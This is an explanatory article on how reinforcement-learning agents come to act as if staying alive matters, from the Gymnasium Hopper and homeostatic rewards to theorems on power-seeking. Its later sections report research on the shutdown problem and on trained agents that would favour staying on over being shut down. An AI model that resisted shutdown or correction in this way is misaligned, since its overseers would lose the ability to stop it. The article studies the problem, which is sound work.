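# Survival-like goals learned in simulation, and whether they carry over to the real world

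## What is a simulated training world, and what does survival mean in one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a numerical signal. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. The environment is very often a program too, a simulated world that computes the result of each action. In many of these worlds, a run stops when the agent falls over, starves or loses. Agents that train there for long enough tend to avoid such endings, and an onlooker might easily describe them as wanting to stay alive. How this behaviour arises, and whether any of it remains when the same agent controls a real machine, both depend on what "alive" means inside the simulation.

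### A one-legged example

Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, a page in the manual of the Gymnasium software library, describes one of the standard worlds. The agent controls a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a single foot, and its task is to hop to the right. At every step the agent receives an observation of eleven numbers, which give the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the three joints, and six velocities. It responds with an action, three numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torques at the joints. A physics engine then computes how the body moves over the next 0.008 seconds.

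The state is the full condition of the body and world at a given moment, and an observation may leave part of it out. The hopper's observation omits its horizontal position by default, so the agent does not receive a measurement of how far it has traveled. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. It is usually a neural network, which is in effect a large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine which torques the policy applies in response to which readings.

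At each step, the hopper gets 1 point for being "healthy", plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a tiny penalty for large torques. "Healthy" means only that the torso is higher than 0.7 metres (it starts at about 1.25) and tilts by less than 0.2 radians (roughly 11 degrees), and that every other reading stays between -100 and 100.

An episode is one run from start to finish. The hopper starts upright, with small random changes to its position and speed. If it stops being healthy, the episode terminates and the hopper earns no more reward. If it is still up after 1,000 steps, or eight seconds of simulated time, the episode stops, which the Farama Foundation calls truncation. Termination, the hopper's equivalent of death, is a configuration setting. If the designer switches it off, the hopper can fall, lie on the floor and still earn points by wriggling to the right.

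Training is meant to increase the long-run sum of rewards, called the return, rather than the reward at any single step. Later rewards count for less in this sum, which is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. MushroomRL, another library, has a version of the same hopper in which γ is 0.99 by default (*Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.hopper*), so a point that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point now.

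The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there onwards under its current policy. A hopper that stands still earns only its 1 point per step. The value of its state is close to 100 if it will keep standing, but about 9.6 if it has begun to topple and has ten steps left. The current reward is the same in both cases and the formula contains no penalty for falling, so the difference comes entirely from the future reward that the toppling hopper will miss.

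A new policy produces more or less random torques, and the hopper soon falls. In some runs it lasts a little longer or travels a little further. A typical learning algorithm compares the return that followed an action with the return it had predicted, then adjusts the parameters to make actions that did better than predicted more probable. After a great many episodes, the network produces hops without anyone telling it how to balance. It has acquired a survival-like goal only in a thin sense, meaning a learned tendency to keep an episode going or to keep the variables of a body within safe limits, with no wish or feeling implied.

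### Other worlds, and the reasons for simulating

Researchers use physics simulators like the hopper's mainly to train robots. In a game, the important rule is the win condition, which may be a score, a finish line or outlasting the opponents. Staying in play may matter only because it helps the agent win. In a resource world, the agent has a body that runs down, and it has to find food and sometimes avoid poison or predators. In a simulated population, many agents live together, and those that last long enough leave copies of themselves with small variations.

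A resource world can be very small. In *On Reward Function for Survival*, Yoshida (2016) tested a learning agent on a grid of nine squares that held one food object and one poisonous one, both unlabeled. The agent had a battery that ranged from 0 to 100, lost 1 point per step and gained 5 per meal. At a level of 60, the agent was certain to survive the step. Its chance was about 0.67 at 40 and about 0.20 at 100, so overcharging could also kill it. Eating poison halved its chance of surviving. An agent that acted at random lasted no more than 25 steps, while the trained one kept its battery near 60, lived longer and typically ate no poison.

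Being alive therefore means something different in each world. The hopper dies as soon as it crosses a fixed threshold, while Yoshida's agent dies at random, with a probability that depends on its battery and diet. The two worlds share the idea of a viability zone, which Yoshida took from the study of animals. It is the region of bodily variables, such as energy and water, within which a creature counts as alive.

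Researchers train robots in simulation partly because real ones are expensive, need supervision and can do damage while they learn, as *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out. Modern simulators can also run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, each faster than real time, and repeat an experiment exactly. Easy resets matter as much as speed, because a program can put a fallen simulated hopper back on its foot immediately, whereas somebody would have to walk over and pick up a real one.

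The drawback of training in simulation is the sim-to-real gap, or reality gap, which is the difference between a simulated and a real environment that makes a policy behave differently in the two. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish this from the performance gap, which is the difference between the return a policy earns in simulation and in reality. A small performance gap doesn't prove that a policy works, since a hopping robot that falls over immediately in both environments would have almost no gap.

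### From the homeostat to learning agents

The idea that survival means staying within limits is older than reinforcement learning. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps an organism's "essential variables" within physiological limits. One of his examples was blood glucose, which should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. Several mechanisms push it back when it strays, and some, such as appetite, work by sending the animal out into its surroundings. The hopper's permitted ranges of height and tilt play the same role in a much simpler body.

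Ashby also built a machine called the homeostat to test his reasoning, completing it in 1948. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sent current to the others, so moving one magnet disturbed the rest. The essential variables were the magnets' deviations from the centre. Whenever a magnet swung out to about 45 degrees, a stepping switch in its unit moved to the next of 25 settings, whose values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The four switches together gave 390,625 combinations, and they kept stepping until the magnets settled.

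In one trial, with a single unit feeding back into itself, the operator reversed a connection so that the unit drove its own magnet away from the centre. The first new setting brought the magnet back. After another reversal, three settings failed before a fourth worked. Ashby contrasted this with an automatic pilot with its aileron connections reversed, which would keep increasing the aeroplane's roll, whereas a machine built on his principle would change its own wiring until the roll stopped. The homeostat moved a switch only when a variable went out of bounds, and it had no reward to maximise and no estimate of the future.

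Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, pursued a similar interest by building wheeled robots. In 1949 he showed the press two electromechanical "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, which steered towards moderate light and away from bright light. Holland (2003), in *The first biologically inspired robots*, explains how they were supposed to recharge themselves. A lamp marked the hutch that held the charger. When a tortoise's battery was full, the lamp was bright enough to make it turn away. As the battery ran down, the amplifier in its circuit weakened, so the lamp no longer triggered avoidance, and the tortoise would drive into the hutch and stay until it had recharged.

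The scheme was elegant because the falling battery charge changed the robot's behaviour directly, so no part of the machine had to represent hunger. Holland found no record of the full recharging cycle ever succeeding, although photographs clearly document a robot entering the hutch. Walter admitted that most of the robots, if left alone, would run out of energy on the way. Yoshida's introduction therefore overstates what they achieved when it credits them with recharging automatically, though they were among the first robots on record designed to preserve themselves. The lamp eventually set the hutch on fire, and the replacement never had a charger.

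Later work added learning. Yoshida lists a 1992 simulation study in which Lin compared several reinforcement-learning designs on a complex survival task. Ogata and Sugano's 1997 robot monitored its own motor temperature and battery level and learned to avoid what disturbed them. Doya and Uchibe's Cyber Rodents, from 2005, could recharge by touching battery packs, and their wireless links let control programs evolve across a group of robots. Yoshida objects that in nearly all of this research the designers wrote the reward by hand, with no guarantee that an agent that maximised it would survive.

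### Three routes to staying alive

An agent may learn to preserve itself because it is rewarded directly for doing so. For example, the hopper gets a point for each healthy step, which engineers call an alive bonus. Homeostatic reward is similar, but the agent is rewarded for bringing variables such as energy closer to a target.

Survival can also be useful only as a means. If a designer sets the hopper's healthy reward to zero, a fall still ends the forward reward, so policies that keep the body up can still collect more. Staying up is then an instrumental goal, one pursued because it helps to reach another. The default hopper task rewards staying up both directly and indirectly. The Farama Foundation lists 3,800 points as the task's reward threshold, and a hopper that scores this over a full episode earns about 2.8 points per step from speed and 1 from health. Nearly three quarters of what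 it would lose in a fall is therefore reward for moving. Watching the hopper balance does not show which part of the reward formula taught it to do so, and finding out requires removing one part and training again.

Selection works without reward. In a population where only the agents that last get copied, tendencies that prolong life will spread, whether or not individual agents learn anything. Ashby called it a truism that "the dead cannot breed", and he applied the idea to single nervous systems, where unstable arrangements tend to destroy themselves and stable ones take their place. The homeostat is closer to this kind of selection than to reward-driven agents, because it dropped the settings that failed. But selection favours staying alive only as far as this leads to more copies, so an agent that dies just after copying itself has lost nothing by that measure.

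### Skill, goal and agency

Suppose engineers load the trained network into a real hopper, and it hops across the laboratory floor. A skill has transferred. It is harder to tell whether a goal has, because we identify a goal by what the behaviour keeps aiming at when circumstances change. The real hopper has a battery, which the simulated one lacked (Aljalbout and colleagues remark that simulators rarely model batteries). With no reading of the battery's charge, the policy would keep hopping with good balance until the power failed. Its apparent effort to survive would turn out to be a disposition to keep the torso above 0.7 metres, which may be useful but isn't a general tendency to stay in working order.

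Even if a goal did carry over, that would not settle much about agency. Ashby was willing to call a thermostat goal-seeking, and he observed that a medieval scientist would have said a pendulum seeks the centre. The hopper clearly has goals in that sense. A stronger sense of agency requires a system to act on its own behalf, with its own existence at stake. Di Paolo (2006), in lecture slides that discuss Ashby's account, says an organism faces disintegration or the loss of its identity if its essential variables leave their limits.

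After the hopper falls, by contrast, the simulator sets its body upright again and the same policy network continues, slightly changed by the episode and usually a little better. A simulated population is closer to the organism's situation, because an agent that fails there leaves no successor. Even so, whoever runs the simulation can save the agent's parameters and start it again.

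## How does reward make an agent act to stay alive?

It takes very little: a positive reward, and an ending that cuts the reward off. Suppose an agent earns r at every step and then dies with probability p. If it survives, it is back in the same position one step later, so its value V must satisfy V = r + γ(1 − p)V. Solving for V gives

V = r / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

With γ = 0.99 and r = 1, a careful gait that causes a fall on one step in a thousand (p = 0.001) has a value of about 91.0, while a reckless gait that causes a fall on one step in fifty (p = 0.02) has a value of about 33.6. A learning algorithm that increases V will therefore move the agent towards the careful gait. The reckless gait would need a reward of about 2.71 per step to match the careful gait's value.

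The risk of death enters the formula only as a multiplier on γ, so it works like extra discounting. The designer's choice of γ therefore also sets how much caution is worth. The careful walker lasts 1,000 steps on average and the reckless one 50. At γ = 0.9, the reckless gait breaks even if it earns 1.17 times as much reward per step as the careful one. At γ = 0.999, it has to earn about 10.5 times as much. At γ = 0, dying would make no difference to the agent's value.

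If r is −1 instead, the two values become −91.0 and −33.6, so the reckless gait is better. An agent that could die at once would do better still, because it would receive only the first −1.

Changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 adds 2 at every step. If episodes never ended, this would raise every policy's value by 200 points and leave their ranking unchanged. When episodes can end, a policy that survives longer collects the extra reward for more steps, so the ranking can change.

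### Death as a reward of zero

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved results of this kind about AIXI, an idealized intelligent agent that is defined mathematically but that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, treats simpler ones as more likely, and picks the action with the highest expected return. Its probabilities for what it will observe next may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the chance that it will die and observe nothing more.

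They then show that, for an agent that maximises value, death in this sense is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. The designer doesn't have to program this zero into the agent, and the agent needs no representation of death to act on it. The zero stays fixed when the designer shifts the other rewards, so whether death is a bad outcome or a good one depends on the reward scale. If an agent knows its true environment and its rewards are never negative, it will avoid any action that is certain to kill it, provided that some other action has positive value. If its rewards are all negative, it will take a fatal action as soon as one is available.

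Both theorems concern certain and immediate death, so they still allow an agent to risk death for more reward. In the example above, a reckless gait that earned 3 points per step would beat the careful one, even though every reward is positive. Such an agent avoids a risk of death only when the reward it expects to lose outweighs the reward it would gain by taking the risk.

Martin and colleagues are interested in the subject because of the shutdown problem, the worry that an agent with a drive for self-preservation might resist being switched off. They tentatively suggest that negative rewards could be a safeguard, since an agent built this way would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

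When AIXI has to learn what its environment is like, it becomes more confident that the environment is safe each time it survives a risk, because only its own death could have shown otherwise. In the long run it becomes certain that it will not die on the path it is taking. It may still believe that an action it never takes, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

The hopper doesn't have this problem because its simulator resets the body after every fall. It has to die many times to learn caution, which an animal can't do and which would be expensive with a real robot.

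### The alive bonus and the agents that stand still

An alive bonus rewards survival directly, but it can also make standing still worth more than moving. Suppose a designer gives the hopper b points for each step it stays on its foot, plus its forward speed v in metres per second, with γ = 0.99. By the value formula, standing still without ever falling is worth 100b. If the only way of moving the learner has found so far is the reckless gait, which leads to a fall on one step in fifty, moving is worth 33.6 × (b + v). That beats standing still only if v is greater than about 2b. With a bonus of 1, the hopper would have to travel at about 2 metres per second, and with a bonus of 5, at nearly 10. With no bonus, any forward movement beats standing still, even if it ends in a fall.

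Mania, Guy and Recht, in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), trained policies with a method that tries random changes to the parameters and moves in the directions that raise the return. Four of the standard tasks (the hopper, a two-legged walker, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid) included an alive bonus in the reward by default. With this bonus, the method found policies that made the bodies stand still for a thousand steps. Mania and colleagues argued that the bonus discourages the early falls through which a learner discovers how to move, so they subtracted it from the reward during training. They also thought the bonus was so large that the official reward threshold for the humanoid meant little as a test of locomotion.

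*Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports a conflicting result. It trained a simulated two-legged walker using the TD3 algorithm with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, then scored all the policies without the bonus for a fair comparison. The default bonus of 1 clearly worked best. When the bonus was too small, the walker fell forward, and when it was too large, the walker stood still.

These findings are compatible, since the two experiments used different learning algorithms and simulators, and earlier work had found that the bonus traps only certain kinds of algorithm. The failure at zero is more instructive. An agent that can't yet walk loses almost no forward reward by falling, so lunging forward and collapsing is about the best it can do. The bonus gives it a reason to stay upright before it has learned any other. But someone has to choose the size of the bonus, and neither 1 nor 5 has any particular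 connection to survival.

### Survival as a probability

Yoshida tried to derive the reward from the goal of staying alive. He gave the agent an "alive" flag, which is 1 at each step if the agent is alive and 0 if it is dead, and looked for the policy most likely to keep the flag at 1 for T steps in a row. For any one course of events, the probability of this is a product, P₁ × P₂ × … × P_T, where each factor is the chance of surviving that step given the state of the body. Reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so the natural move is to take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

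The complication is that a policy can lead to many different courses of events. Its true chance of survival is the average of the products over all of them, and the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. It is always at least as large. The average of the summed logarithms is therefore a lower bound on the quantity that Yoshida wanted to maximise, which means that raising the bound guarantees a minimum level of survival. He reached it by a longer route, through a technique from statistics called variational inference, and it has exactly the form of an ordinary return. The reward for each step is

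r = log P(alive at the next step).

In the nine-square world, an agent with battery level E that has not just eaten poison survives a step with probability exp(−(E − 60)²/1000). The reward is the logarithm of this probability, −(E − 60)²/1000. It is 0 at a battery level of 60, −0.4 at 40 and −1.6 at 100. Eating poison halves the chance of surviving, which adds log 0.5, or about −0.69, to the reward. That is the same reduction as for a step with the battery about 26 points away from 60.

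This scheme gives no points for eating. A meal that raises the battery from 40 to 45 shrinks the penalty from 0.4 to about 0.23, but the same meal at 60 makes the agent slightly worse off. The agent still learned to feed itself, using one of the simplest methods in the field, a table of estimated values for each combination of observation and action.

An agent that maximises the lower bound can end up slightly less likely to survive. For example, one policy might always give a 50 per cent chance of lasting the required time, while another gives 90 per cent in half of all runs and 20 per cent in the rest. The second policy has the higher overall survival rate, at 55 per cent. But the average logarithm of its survival probability is −0.86, against −0.69 for the first, so an agent that maximises the bound would choose the first. Yoshida's reward is therefore a principled proxy for survival that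 also makes the agent somewhat averse to risk.

It also assumes that the agent knows its chance of surviving from one step to the next. Yoshida suggests that evolution might give an animal this knowledge. A robot's designer would have to work out how likely the robot is to fail at a given temperature or battery level, which may be no easier than choosing a bonus. *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment* (Yoshida, 2018), a later version of the work, presents agents that learn in the same way from visual input. In it, Yoshida notes that Ashby's homeostat could not scale up because it searched its settings at random.

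### Why these penalties do not favour death

The reward for Yoshida's agent is the logarithm of a probability, so it is never positive. The argument about the sign of the reward therefore implies that the agent should try to end its episodes as soon as possible.

This problem doesn't arise in Yoshida's derivation. The sum runs over a fixed number of steps, whether or not the agent is still alive, so the agent can't escape the penalties by dying. In his experiment, though, an episode ended when the agent died. Yoshida doesn't discuss this difference, but his agents learned to live longer anyway, and the two gaits help to explain why.

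Suppose the reward at each step is the logarithm of the gait's chance of surviving that step, instead of a flat −1, and death stops the penalties. The careful gait's penalty is about 0.001 per step, which gives it a value of −0.091. The reckless gait's penalty is about 0.020 per step, which gives it a value of −0.68. The careful gait again has the higher value because its penalties are so much smaller, even though they continue for much longer.

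When the risk is small, the penalty for a step is almost exactly the probability of dying in that step. Over a whole life, these penalties add up to roughly the probability of dying at all, with later deaths discounted. This has much the same effect as subtracting one point when the agent dies. For larger risks, the penalty exceeds the probability of death (it is 0.69 for a one-in-two chance) and grows without limit as death becomes certain, so suicide is penalized most.

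In principle, an agent could increase its total reward by lowering its chance of survival. Halving that chance reduces its reward by 0.69 but also removes half of its expected future penalties, so the agent gains overall if those penalties total more than about 1.39 after discounting. This could happen in a world with a large, unavoidable penalty ahead. It does not seem to happen in Yoshida's world, because an agent with a dangerously low battery will probably die before its penalties add up to that much.

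If a designer keeps a flat penalty of −1 per step, death has to be worse than living under that penalty forever, which adds up to −100 points at γ = 0.99. A penalty for dying of more than 100 points makes the careful gait the better choice again. With a smaller one, the agent still gains by dying early, although the designer may well believe that it has solved the problem.

### Reward for returning to a set point

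*A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2011) proposed rewarding the agent for improvement in its bodily condition rather than for the condition itself. The theory was meant to explain animal behavior. Models of homeostasis described how a body corrects a deviation, but not how an animal learns a complicated strategy for finding food. Reinforcement learning covered how animals learn to obtain rewards without explaining what makes something rewarding. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) develops the theory in full.

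The body has several internal variables, such as glucose and temperature, and each has a set point. The "drive" D is a measure of how far the body is from all its set points together. It is the m-th root of the sum of the deviations, each raised to the power n, where m and n are adjustable. With m = n = 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, point out. (The 2014 article attaches that description to m = n = 1, which actually gives the plain sum of the deviations.) The reward for a step is the drop in drive:

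r = D(before) − D(after).

An animal that is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water is at a distance of 5 from its set point. A meal that removes the whole food deficit reduces the distance to 4, so it earns 1 point. If the animal had not been thirsty, the same meal would have reduced the distance from 3 to 0 and earned 3 points. Thirst therefore makes food less rewarding, and Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which one need suppresses another in this way. For suitable values of m and n, the theory also makes food more rewarding to a hungrier animal. Eating past the set point produces a negative reward.

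What does an agent achieve if it maximises rewards like these? Write D₀ for the drive at the start. Each later value of the drive appears twice in the discounted sum of rewards, once as the "after" of one step and once as the "before" of the next. The two nearly cancel, except that the later one carries an extra factor of γ. What remains is

discounted rewards = D₀ − (1 − γ) × discounted deviations.

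Since D₀ is fixed and 1 − γ is positive, the policy that collects the most reward also keeps the discounted sum of deviations smallest. Keramati and Gutkin prove this equivalence, which fails without discounting. At γ = 1, the sum of deviations drops out of the formula, and only the starting and final distances affect the total reward. An agent at distance 5 could go straight to 0 and earn 5 points, or it could stray to 9 first and then go to 0, earning −4 and then 9, which also totals 5. With γ = 0.9, the direct route still earns 5, but the detour earns only 4.1. The theory thus suggests that animals should discount the future because otherwise they would lose no reward by putting off correcting a dangerous deviation.

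Their proof covers trajectories that finish at the set point. If a trajectory ends elsewhere because the agent has died, the same algebra leaves one extra term, equal to the penalty the agent would have received by staying at its final deviation forever. An agent that starves therefore gets the same return as if it had stayed that hungry forever, so this form of reward gives it no incentive to die early unless staying alive would mean even larger deviations.

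Keramati and Gutkin also ask how an animal could learn to avoid lethal states without entering them, the difficulty AIXI faced. They simulated an agent that could raise or lower a single internal variable by one unit at a time, starting 30 units from the set point. The agent knew nothing at first and moved at random. Long random runs in one direction are improbable, so it usually turned back before it had gone far, and by then it had learned that steps away from the set point were punishing. In a million trials, it never went further than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 agents that ran for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units.

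This works because danger in that world increases gradually and the agent can always step back. A hopper that has tilted too far can't step back. The drive gives early warning of hunger or overheating, but it would have to include something like torso tilt to give early warning of a fall.

The agents can also learn to act before anything has gone wrong. In a 1980 experiment, rats received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent learned the same response when it could choose whether to warm itself at the cue, because warming up early made the later deviation smaller. Ashby's homeostat could not do this because it could only react.

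The weak point of a homeostatic reward is the estimate of what a meal will do to the body. Keramati and Gutkin suppose that animals base this estimate on taste, since digestion takes time. If the estimate is wrong, the reward no longer matches what the body needs. They modelled very palatable food by adding a fixed bonus to its reward, and the simulated agent kept eating past its set point and settled at a level above it. An agent trained on a homeostatic reward learns to regulate the measurements used to calculate that reward, which protects its body only if those measurements are accurate.

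### Simulated bodies that have to feed themselves

The early simulations had only a few states and actions, and "eat" was often one of the actions. A robot, however, has to move its joints to reach food. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) combined homeostatic reward with deep reinforcement learning, using a large neural network as the policy to control the motors of a simulated body directly. They compared several definitions of homeostatic reward from earlier studies, and the one that used the difference in drive performed best.

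Yoshida's logarithmic penalty is also a drive. In the nine-square world it is the squared distance from a battery level of 60, divided by 1,000. The 2016 agent was penalized by this amount at every step, whereas an agent on Keramati and Gutkin's scheme would receive only the change in it. If eating raised the battery from 40 to 45, the 2016 agent's penalty would fall from 0.4 to 0.225, while the other agent would get a positive reward of about 0.18 at that moment. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin relate rewarding the change to reward shaping, a technique that adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Both schemes favor staying near the set point, but rewarding the change makes it more obvious which action helped.

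The most detailed test is by Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*. Their agent is a four-legged body with eight motorised joints, in a walled arena with ten red and ten blue balls of food. Its network receives 27 numbers about its posture and movement, 40 about the direction and distance of nearby food, and two about its internal levels of "red" and "blue" nutrient. The set point for each nutrient is 0. In the basic version, each level falls by 0.00015 per step of 0.05 seconds, and eating a ball of the matching colour raises it by 0.1. The agent dies if either level leaves the range from −1 to 1. Without food, an agent starting at the set point would starve in between five and six minutes. To survive a full 50-minute episode, it has to eat roughly 80 balls of each colour.

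The reward is 100 times the drop in squared distance from the set point. An agent that lacks 0.3 of the blue nutrient and has enough red earns 5 points for eating a blue ball, but loses 1 point for eating the same ball when it needs nothing. The agent gets no bonus for staying alive and no reward for forward speed, so it has to learn to walk in order to reach food. Using squared distance departs from the original theory, in which one need dampens the reward for another. In the example of hunger and thirst, the meal now earns 9 points whether or not the animal is thirsty.

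Yoshida and colleagues tested whether such agents balance their diets as animals do. When biologists give animals a single food with the wrong mixture of nutrients, some species stop eating when they are closest to their ideal intake. Others accept an excess of one nutrient equal to the shortage of the other, and a few regulate one nutrient and ignore the other. The simulated agents showed all three patterns when the researchers changed only the simulated metabolism and kept the reward function and learning settings the same. To get equal excess and shortage, for example, they let the body convert a surplus of one nutrient into whichever it lacked. Changing the weight of each nutrient in the reward also shifted the long-term diet.

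The researchers picked each metabolic rule with one of the patterns in mind, so the resemblance to animals is partly by design. The experiment is better evidence for the narrower claims that a network controlling joint torques can balance two competing needs over thousands of steps, and that the agent's diet depends as much on its body as on its reward.

Yoshida and colleagues also reduced the reward slightly when the agent used large torques or tilted its torso away from upright, to make training easier, so hunger was not the agent's only reason to stay on its feet. Designers of real robots are also beginning to reward the regulation of bodily variables. Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) do this with motor temperature in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*.

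## Can survival behaviour arise when survival is not rewarded?

Survival behaviour can in principle arise without a reward for survival, since even a hopper that earns nothing for being healthy loses its forward reward when it falls. Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell have argued that almost any goal can similarly give an agent a reason to survive. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims would help with so many final goals that a broad range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Staying in operation is the obvious example, since being switched off would make most goals harder to reach. Sceptics have replied that the argument projects a human drive onto machines.

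The thesis is about which behaviours would be useful to an agent, but a learning algorithm may never discover them. The mathematics is mostly about whether a behaviour would be useful, and the experiments are mostly about whether algorithms discover it.

### One dead end against three exits

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a version of the thesis. They model a world as a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Each state has a reward, but they don't specify how large it is. They ask which action would be optimal for most possible choices of rewards.

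Suppose an agent can go left or right. Going left leads to a dead end, where it stays forever. Going right leads to a junction with three exits, each leading to another state where the agent can stay forever. Every state gets an independent random reward between 0 and 1. With very little discounting, only the final state matters, because the agent spends nearly all its time there. Each of the four final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them are on the right. Going right is therefore optimal with probability 3/4, or n/(n + 1) if the junction has n exits.

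Discounting weakens the effect. Let D be the reward of the dead end, J the reward of the junction, and M the largest of the three exit rewards. The right-hand route takes one step longer to reach a final state, and comparing the two discounted sums shows that it is better when

D < (1 − γ)J + γM.

If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that D falls below a given number in that range equals that number. J averages 1/2 and M averages 3/4, so the probability that going right is optimal is 1/2 + γ/4. This is about 0.75 at γ = 0.99. It is 1/2 at γ = 0, because an agent that looks only one step ahead gains nothing from having more exits later.

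Turner and colleagues define "most" without using random draws. Any four different rewards, say 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the final states in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the largest reward behind one of the three exits. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward should therefore go right in three quarters of the arrangements. They also define a state's "power" as, roughly, the reward per step that an optimal agent could achieve from there onwards, averaged over many possible reward functions. In the random version of the example, the dead end has a power of 1/2 and the junction has a power of 3/4.

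The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost is immediately to the left, moving left leads to a "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of situations the player could reach. For most ways of assigning rewards to those situations, a player that maximises average reward avoids the ghost, even though hardly any of these reward functions resemble the game's real score. The reasoning also applies to shutdown if the designer models it as a state the agent cannot leave.

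Death ranks low in this count only because it is one state among many. By the same theorem, a robot that maximises average reward tends not to stay forever at any particular spot in a room. It can still pass through that spot and move on, though, whereas it can't leave a terminal state.

Turner and colleagues also let the reward for being dead vary, so a quarter of the reward arrangements in the small example give the agent its highest reward for dying. Martin, Everitt and Hutter instead fix this reward at zero in their theorems about AIXI, so whether the agent prefers to survive depends on the signs of the other rewards. If death is worth zero and the three exits have random rewards between −1 and 1, the chance that at least one exit is better than death is 7/8. Whether most reward functions favour survival therefore depends a good deal on which reward functions one counts.

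### From optimal policies to trained ones

The theorem covers optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Trained policies are rarely optimal, and even the hopper's observations are incomplete. Turner and colleagues also give every arrangement of the rewards equal weight, although they acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards.

The action that leads to more power is not always optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a small world where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of random reward functions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that power is instrumentally useful, but points out that in many situations no option offers clearly more power than the others, so we can't use this usefulness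 to predict what an agent will choose. Survival is an easier case than most because a terminated agent has no options.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. Turner and Tadepalli found that many ways of making decisions are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing the rewards can change the agent's choice. If one action lets the agent reach more possible targets than another, the agent will take it under most reward settings. This covers some agents that learn from experience and whose policies are far from optimal.

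*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) applies this result to an agent that has finished training. Training tests an agent's behaviour only in the states it visits, and many reward functions would make that behaviour optimal. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent has learned one of these functions as its goal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" led to the same behaviour. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. In this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skill in a new situation but pursues a goal that its designers didn't intend.

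Suppose the trained agent reaches an unfamiliar state, where one action shuts it down and the others lead to further unfamiliar states. Training has not fixed the rewards of any of these states, so a goal that fits the training will still fit it if their rewards are reshuffled. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some of the other states repeatedly. If shutdown is the best choice under a particular goal, swapping its reward with that of one of those states makes staying on the better choice. When n states can take part in such a swap, at least n goals favour staying on for every one that favours shutdown, a proportion of at least n/(n + 1). With three such states, the proportion is at least 3/4, as in the example of the fork.

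The true proportion can be much higher. At γ = 0.99, a state the agent can stay in is worth 100 times its reward. If shutdown and three such states all have random rewards between 0 and 1, shutdown is best only when its reward is more than 100 times each of the other rewards, which happens about once in four million draws. The proportion drops to exactly 3/4 for goals that reward only one of the four states.

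Krakovna and Kramar list strong assumptions behind their result. The agent must have learned a goal, and training must have picked that goal at random from those compatible with training. Rewards can't be negative, since shutdown might then be a way to escape them. The agent must also be unable to get from the new state back to any state it visited in training. This last assumption would exclude many cases that matter to a robot's designer, because a robot in an unfamiliar building may still stand, turn and stumble in ways it did during training.

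Most importantly, the optimal agent in these proofs already knows which actions would keep it alive, while a learner has to find them. In *Learning to Locomote*, the walker trained without an alive bonus did not find them.

### Forts, ramps and surfing on boxes

Agents can nevertheless discover long sequences of useful steps that nobody rewards. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in teams of one to three. The arena contained walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each time step, the hiders earned a point if they were all out of sight and lost a point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. For the first 40 per cent of each game, the seekers could not move and neither side scored. All the agents could move objects and lock them in place,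 but they earned no points for doing so.

At first, the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were pushing boxes together into shelters and locking them. Another 75 million games later, the seekers had learned to use a ramp to jump inside. Within 10 million more, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before they built anything. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let an agent move while holding a box underneath it. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before they started building.

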